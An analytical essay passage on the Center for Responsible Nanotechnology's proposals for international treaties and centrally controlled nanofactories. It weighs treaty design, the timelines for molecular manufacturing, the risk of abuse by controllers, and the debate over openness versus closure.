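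A state could still refuse to join, or join and later withdraw. All three weapons treaties have had states that stayed out, left or broke the rules. Withholding nanofactories would be the obvious penalty, but if Phoenix was right about black markets, it would lead to the unrestricted factories the treaty was supposed to prevent.

Force was another possibility. In May 2008 Treder was encouraged by growing support for a "Responsibility to Protect", the idea that other countries may intervene when a government fails to protect its people. Burma's rulers were then obstructing aid after a cyclone, and people were seriously discussing an invasion under United Nations authority, but none followed. If governments would not use force against Burma, they would be even less likely to use it against a state that might have advanced weapons.

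The blogger Movanet (2007) responded to Treder's idea for an International Nanotechnology Arms Control Treaty in *A Nanotechnology Arms Control Treaty?*. He argued that small weapons would suit small groups, so a treaty would have to cover companies and individuals as well as states. He wanted a "policing treaty" but did not specify who would have the power to search or arrest.

Max More, a futurist whose article appeared alongside Treder's talk, doubted that regulators would see the worst devices, since no terrorist would submit one for approval. He also feared that global regulation would impose the most restrictive country's policies on everyone. His first objection is weaker against CRN's plan than against ordinary product regulation, because a working lock would stop production even if the terrorist never sought approval. The second is harder to answer without knowing how members would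 vote.

### Starting with a weaker treaty

The law professors Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester proposed a more gradual route in *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, first published in 2006. A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets goals, creates institutions and requires members to share information, but contains few other obligations. Members add stricter rules later through agreements called protocols. The three were concerned with nanotechnology in general, much of which already existed, but like CRN they wanted an official process in place before problems occurred.

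The main example was the United Nations climate convention. Governments negotiated it in 18 months and opened it for signature in 1992, and 192 states eventually joined. It contained no binding cuts in emissions. The Kyoto Protocol added them in 1997, but only for industrialized countries, with targets for 2008 to 2012. Countries therefore created the institution quickly, but the first period of binding limits began 16 years after the convention opened for signature.

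For molecular manufacturing, such a treaty could have given governments a place to meet, share research and prepare inspections at little cost. It would have been far easier to join than CRN's complete system. But if someone had built a nanofactory during those 16 years, the new institution would have had few powers to deal with it. A framework convention would suit slow development of the technology better than the sudden development CRN feared.

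The article's respondents disagreed about the timing of joint development. Lynn Bergeson doubted that the necessary parties were ready for it, and David Rejeski wondered whether competition and government inaction left room for negotiations. Brent Blackwelder of Friends of the Earth wanted a moratorium first.

### The Task Force

In August 2005 CRN formed a Global Task Force to turn its general demands into workable policies. The immediate reason was a plan by the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a large research organization, to draw up a technical roadmap for molecular manufacturing. CRN feared that the roadmap would speed up the engineering while policy fell further behind.

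Treder planned to use the Delphi method, which collects experts' judgments over several rounds. Experts in different fields would first define the problems. Separate groups would then compare policies to find conflicts, such as a military measure that would cause economic harm, and try to combine the results. Finally, CRN would publish recommendations and promote them to organizations able to act on them.

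By March 2006 the group had recruited members from five continents and prepared 11 essays for the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions*, with a second set to follow. The founders told Nanotechnology Now that reaching policy conclusions would "not be a quick process", and that the work so far had confirmed their belief that there were no simple solutions. The discussions had also led CRN, which had generally played down self-replicating nanorobots, to think it irresponsible not to study their deliberate release.

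CRN later produced a series of scenarios, one of them written as a presidential commission's account of how a crisis began. CRN's *Nano Tomorrows* presents them as a starting point for discussion and warns that a response that works well in one scenario may be dangerous in another. This is sensible advice for planners, but it also gives reason to doubt that anyone could have settled the design of a global institution so early. The essays and scenarios explored the problem but did not supply rules on membership, inspections or enforcement.

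### Ten years or twenty

In the October 2003 announcement, Treder said that creating the institutions "might take as long as twenty years". Two months earlier, Phoenix had said that molecular manufacturing might take only ten years. If both were right, the technology would arrive around 2013 and the institutions around 2023, leaving a decade without adequate controls. If molecular manufacturing instead took three decades, Phoenix's longer estimate, the institutions would be ready ten years before the technology.

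The estimate for the institutions was reasonable, as the climate treaties suggest. The ten-year estimate for the technology was much weaker. Phoenix's 2005 paper, which grew out of a presentation to a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, divided the work into three milestones:

1. controlling the assembly of individual molecules;
2. using the resulting machines to build more such machines;
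3. combining their output into large products.

Phoenix thought researchers had "almost" reached the first milestone, citing a machine made of DNA that could assemble chosen DNA strands and microscopes that could move single atoms. But by his own figures, the second was still far off. A two-kilogram microscope that placed ten carbon atoms a second would need about 300 million billion years to place its own weight. (He gave six billion billion, apparently through an arithmetic slip.) A machine a million times smaller in each dimension, working a million times faster, might do it in about ten seconds. Progress therefore depended on making tiny machines that worked reliably and could build others, which nobody had done.

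In 2008 Treder wrote that the debate over feasibility seemed "largely over", pointing to progress in related technologies. That progress made the first milestone more credible but did not settle when, or whether, anyone would reach the other two. Open Philanthropy's 2015 review found no consensus on feasibility. The version on the website of its partner GiveWell, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), reported that molecular manufacturing received little explicit attention in academia, although DNA nanotechnology and scanning probe microscopy were active fields. In February 2018 Umbrello, in *Designing a Nano-Safe Future*, still described molecular manufacturing as a technology that did not yet exist.

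Treder's twenty years ended in October 2023, and as of December 2026 there is no publicly known nanofactory and no international body to administer one. Phoenix's outer estimate runs until 2033. The missing decade that CRN feared did not occur, because the technology was not developed on the early schedule.

CRN's case for starting early depended only on a serious chance that a nanofactory would arrive before governments could prepare, even if none was built by 2013. With so little agreement on feasibility, that chance justified an inexpensive forum for governments and research into inspections, but it was a much weaker reason to build a full system for licensing and policing machines that might never exist. Treder acknowledged in 2008 that an international administration might not be necessary, and hoped that the world would meanwhile gain experience in managing other global problems together.

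## Keeping central control from being abused

An administration that could stop nanofactories from making any dangerous product could also stop them from making harmless ones. Under the plan Phoenix and Treder proposed in 2003, whoever ran the central controller would approve every job and could record everything a household had made. They could also refuse designs to a town that had annoyed them, or shut down its nanofactories remotely. If nanofactories had replaced most ordinary industry by then, a family without a working one might struggle to get basic goods.

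CRN knew that central control could be abused. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix listed "worldwide oppressive governance" among the risks of molecular manufacturing, and wrote that the risks might require some form of international regulation. Treder had been blunter in IEET's *A Time to Prepare*, predicting that the public would be the "one sure loser" in a struggle between anarchy and oppression.

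### How the controllers could do harm

In his December 2002 paper, Phoenix argued that if nobody could stop the technology from spreading, somebody would have to watch permanently for people building dangerous devices. An outbreak of gray goo, or of what he called "time bomb dust", might require a quick and invasive response. A nanotechnology police force would therefore need "broad powers to exert force on random people or property", and Phoenix thought it crucial that the police be incorruptible.

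He relied partly on the Guardian rules for this. "Shun trading" and "Be exclusive" would help prevent bribery. He also thought rules such as "Take vengeance" and "Deceive for the sake of the task" were probably necessary, though they made many people uncomfortable. The Guardian rules may protect a police force from bribery, but they do little to stop it obeying an abusive government. Outsiders would also find it hard to investigate an exclusive force whose officers were allowed to lie.

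Cost would do little to limit government surveillance, leaving only law and politics to prevent total surveillance. Treder estimated that, for about a million dollars, a nanofactory could build enough networked cameras for governments to "watch our every move." That is less than a fiftieth of a cent for each person alive in 2005.

CRN also worried that people would die for lack of products that the controllers could have allowed. It told Cascio that legal restrictions had already made some lifesaving medicines artificially scarce. Similar limits on molecular manufacturing, whether from military secrecy, needless safety rules or intellectual property law, could lead to millions of unnecessary deaths.

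CRN's plan would have made such limits easier to enforce. Phoenix and Treder expected to need further regulation "to preserve the interests of existing commercial and military institutions", and the owner of a design in their library could set its license terms. Today, a government facing an epidemic can let a local manufacturer copy a patented drug. Under CRN's plan, it would also need the cooperation of whoever ran the library, because local nanofactories would not otherwise make the drug.

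Phoenix also feared that a successful organization would take over work it was unfit to do. He cited American companies that had sent men to beat up striking workers, and he blamed the fall of the Soviet Union largely on its use of Guardian rules to run commerce and information. He thought an organization that overreached would eventually fail, but that nanotechnology would develop too quickly for the world to wait for that. If an organization held the wrong kind of power for even a few years, its opponents might be tempted into a "radical and destructive solution".

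The unsigned Nanotechnology Now page on risks describes how repression could also lead to more repression. Governments and businesses would restrict the technology, partly to keep goods scarce. A black market would supply goods to the public and weapons to criminals, and the authorities would respond by tightening the restrictions. If this is right, excessive control endangers security as well as liberty.

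### The five conditions

CRN gave Cascio five conditions for responsible use of the technology, and Treder (2006), in *Irresponsible Nanotechnology*, repeated them that November:

1. take effective precautions against a new arms race;
2. prevent any single nation, bloc of nations or multinational corporation from gaining a monopoly;
3. share the benefits as widely as possible, to avoid a "nano-divide";
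4. recognize that the environmental effects could be good or bad, and adopt sensible global regulations;
5. guard against severe economic disruption, social chaos and the suffering they would cause.

Only the condition on monopoly directly limits who may hold power. It covers nations, blocs and corporations but omits the most obvious candidate, the international administration itself, which would have a monopoly on approving products. None of the conditions mentions privacy or the right to appeal a refusal. CRN told Cascio that it wanted to "maximize liberty without allowing any devastating uses", but it gave no rule for choosing between these goals when they conflicted.

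### Would the safeguards work?

Phoenix's earliest safeguard, proposed in his post for the Foresight Institute, was a balance of power among his three branches. He wanted this balance at the top "rather than democracy", though each branch could be democratic internally. He modeled it on the US government, where voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but he did not explain how the public could remove a branch's leaders. He also included "propaganda" among the organization's tasks, which makes outside supervision more important.

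If all three branches had to approve a design, any one of them could keep a useful product out of the catalog, but if one branch's approval were enough, the most careless branch would set the safety standard. The Guardian branch would be the only one with armed officers, and if it ignored a compromise, the others could do little except withhold money or research.

Phoenix later preferred separate organizations, which would at least have separate leaders. But under the 2003 plan, the factories would still depend on one central library, so whichever organization ran it would have power over the others.

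Phoenix saw free designs as a better protection against high prices. He wanted volunteers to have "free rein to design and give away any product" other than weapons and other prohibited items. A free water pump would limit what any company could charge for its own. He thought companies could still sell convenience and style, just as Microsoft Windows sold well even though Linux was free, because Linux was harder to use.

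A volunteer's pump would have to pass the same safety review as a company's, but the volunteer would have no sales to pay for it. An expensive approval process could therefore drive out free designs even without a ban. Phoenix also worried that volunteers, who tended to "shun authority", would become frustrated and get illicit factories. He pointed out that medical researchers already submit their experiments on people to review boards, and he hoped training would give designers a similar culture of responsibility. But unlike medical researchers, an anonymous volunteer may have no job or grants to lose.

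CRN also wanted everyone to have "at least a minimal molecular manufacturing capacity". This would help people who could not pay, but not people whom the controllers wanted to punish, because the factories would need permission for every job and the controllers could refuse it. One possible remedy is to give each household a second, simpler machine that could make a fixed set of essentials, such as water filters and hand tools, and that no official could switch off. Phoenix and Treder disliked fixed libraries because somebody might reprogram them, but without some machine of this kind, CRN could not guarantee a minimum.

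### Keeping the rules light

Phoenix's hope that light regulation would leave little demand for illicit factories was not new. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* recommends rules that cause little trouble for legitimate work but make dangerous work very difficult. It also warns that people who fear risk will push for "crude and oppressive regulations" and that companies will try to escape regulation entirely.

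Max More explained why officials would probably become stricter. A regulator who approves a harmful product may make the front page and lose their job, while one who blocks a beneficial product will probably hear nothing, because nobody can see the people it would have helped. More said the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been severely criticized over thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. In fact, the FDA had kept the drug off the American market, and President Kennedy gave the reviewer responsible a medal. This supports More's point better than his own version does, because a regulator was praised for refusing a drug.

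This bias would do far more damage in a nanofactory library than in a drug agency, because the library would cover most manufactured goods. More suggested reducing it by having agencies publish their forecasting methods and appoint somebody to argue against each major decision. CRN's reviewers could have done the same, assigning one person to argue for any product they meant to refuse.

More's two objections to regulation were that terrorists would ignore it and that global rules might spread the most restrictive policy. He was criticizing Bill Joy and the precautionary principle, not CRN, which also rejected the strict form of that principle. He preferred alternatives such as industry standards, self-regulation and pressure from investors. But terrorists would ignore those even more easily than a law, so his first objection counts at least as much against his own proposals.

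His worry about restrictive countries applies to CRN's plan, but the library's location tags partly address it by letting a country forbid a product at home without forbidding it elsewhere. This would work for a birth-control device, but not for anything so small and dangerous that other countries would fear its being smuggled in and press for a worldwide ban.

### The exchange on openness

When Cascio argued for openness in 2006, CRN called total closure versus total openness a false choice and compared both with a partly closed world.

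CRN concluded that even a "planet-wide dictator approach would not be safe". It said a total lockdown would probably prevent hobbyists from building gray goo as long as nobody in power was "insanely stupid", but it did not think anyone could count on that. It also quoted Benjamin Franklin's remark that three people can keep a secret if two of them are dead. Even a well-meaning dictator would need engineers, guards and officials, and any of them might steal a design or make a disastrous mistake.

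In a partly closed world, governments would outlaw open-source designs, but people could still get bootleg or independently built nanofactories. CRN thought criminals and rebellious hobbyists would remain a danger, and that outlawing such designs without being able to prevent them was "almost certainly" bad policy. It expected governments to try anyway. Preventing the designs would require a worldwide ban on private ownership of nanofactories, which CRN called "likely impossible, and certainly oppressive".

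CRN thinks an open world would be little more dangerous than the partly closed one and better able to defend itself. Freitas quotes a historical example from Reynolds that supports this view. Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and in the Second World War German missiles bombarded London "rather than the other way around". But this is weak evidence for openness, because a military program built those missiles.

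CRN tentatively suggested that a million groups with access would be little worse than a thousand, but this depends on how dangerous each group is. Suppose each group independently has the same chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If that chance is one in a hundred, a disaster is almost certain with a thousand groups, so a million can hardly increase the risk. If it is one in a million, the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent with a thousand groups and 63 percent with a million.

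CRN's suggestion is more plausible if the groups differ. The first thousand would probably include armies and organized criminals, whereas most of the next million would be ordinary households. CRN pointed out that with only a thousand groups, everyone else would be "at their mercy". But a single household could release something terrible, and the suggestion depends on defenders being able to keep up.

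### Did CRN contradict its 2003 plan?

In a 2003 press release carried by Nanotechnology Now, Phoenix said that in many areas a "middle-of-the-road solution is demonstrably safer than either extreme". Three years later, CRN told Cascio that partial closure, which was one such solution, was hardly safer than openness. The two statements can be reconciled because the restricted nanofactory was a different middle-of-the-road solution. Anyone could own one and give away approved designs, and there would be no bootleg factories if its locks held.

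However, the locks would have to hold almost perfectly. If they failed, people would have bootleg factories while the law still forbade unapproved designs, the partly closed world that CRN had described to Cascio. Honest owners would still ask permission for every job, while criminals would not. If the locks held, everybody would depend on the people running a worldwide controller, and CRN had just said that nobody could count on people in power to avoid stupid mistakes.

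In the interview, CRN did not withdraw its proposals for a permanent connection and central permission. Its preference for restricting only particular dangerous uses is compatible with the 2003 plan, but under the 2006 argument there must be a way to correct the controller's mistakes, and the plan did not include one.

### Other responses

Few writers seem to have responded directly to CRN's plan. Cascio did, but he was a member of CRN's task force. Michael Buerger, another member, asked as a layman in *From The Enlightenment to N-Lightenment*, "When do I get to play with the new toy?" His question suggests that it would be hard to make the public wait.

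James Hughes, who spoke at the same 2005 workshop as Treder and More, offered a democratic alternative without addressing CRN. He supported institutions to monitor and regulate dangerous technologies, but he also thought people had a right to use technology to control their own bodies, brains and reproduction. On his view, individuals would make many of the decisions about designs for birth control and psychoactive drugs that Phoenix had given to his proposed organization.

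Skeptics wrote less about abuse than about whether the technology was feasible. Open Philanthropy was "highly uncertain" that policy research would be effective without more agreement on feasibility. Umbrello and Baum (2018) shared that doubt in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* but included surveillance among the areas the technology could affect.

### Phoenix changes his mind

In August 2014, Nick Beckstead of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute interviewed Phoenix for Open Philanthropy's investigation of molecular manufacturing. GiveWell summarized the interview in its own words in *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). Phoenix compared developing the technology through a government crash program like the Manhattan Project, possibly in secret, with gradual public work by "makers", meaning hobbyists and academics who cooperated or competed loosely. He thought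 the makers were safer, which GiveWell records as a reversal of his earlier position.

His reasons were that the makers' work would have no military component, would advance gradually enough for society to adjust, and would be less likely to give one country a destabilizing lead. A crash program might succeed in as little as ten years, with no warning. Some people expected to detect such a program if top physicists and chemists stopped publishing, but Phoenix thought a government could manage with less famous scientists.

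Phoenix thought a well-planned effort had a reasonable chance of building structures of about a cubic micron within five years. His model was RepRap, a project begun in 2005 to build a machine that could print its own plastic parts. Tiny motors might later let makers arrange billions of molecules a second, and he expected that stage to last five to ten years. If each molecule weighed 1,000 times as much as a hydrogen atom, a billion a second would add up to about 50 micrograms a year. That is too slow to arm a country, so there would be time to spot dangers as they developed.

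The early stages look safer than a secret military program, but the later ones may not, because governments can also read the results that makers publish. An army could wait until hobbyists had solved the hardest problems and then finish the work in secret. Phoenix also thought that nanofactories would be much easier to use for attack than for defense, which weakens CRN's 2006 argument that openness would help the defenders. He took some hope from biotechnology, where people had not pursued many of the dangerous uses open to them. But before anyone paid for kits that hobby groups could use, he wanted experts to check whether the technology was too dangerous for makers to develop at all.

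In 2014 Phoenix compared the makers with a crash program that would belong to one or more governments and might be secret, not with the open program for all countries that CRN had urged in 2005. An open international program could also keep any one country from getting far ahead. It would probably be less gradual than the makers' work, since Treder had wanted it to move quickly, but it could design the locks before anyone had a nanofactory. Makers working separately would have no central controller to connect their machines to, and little reason to build one.
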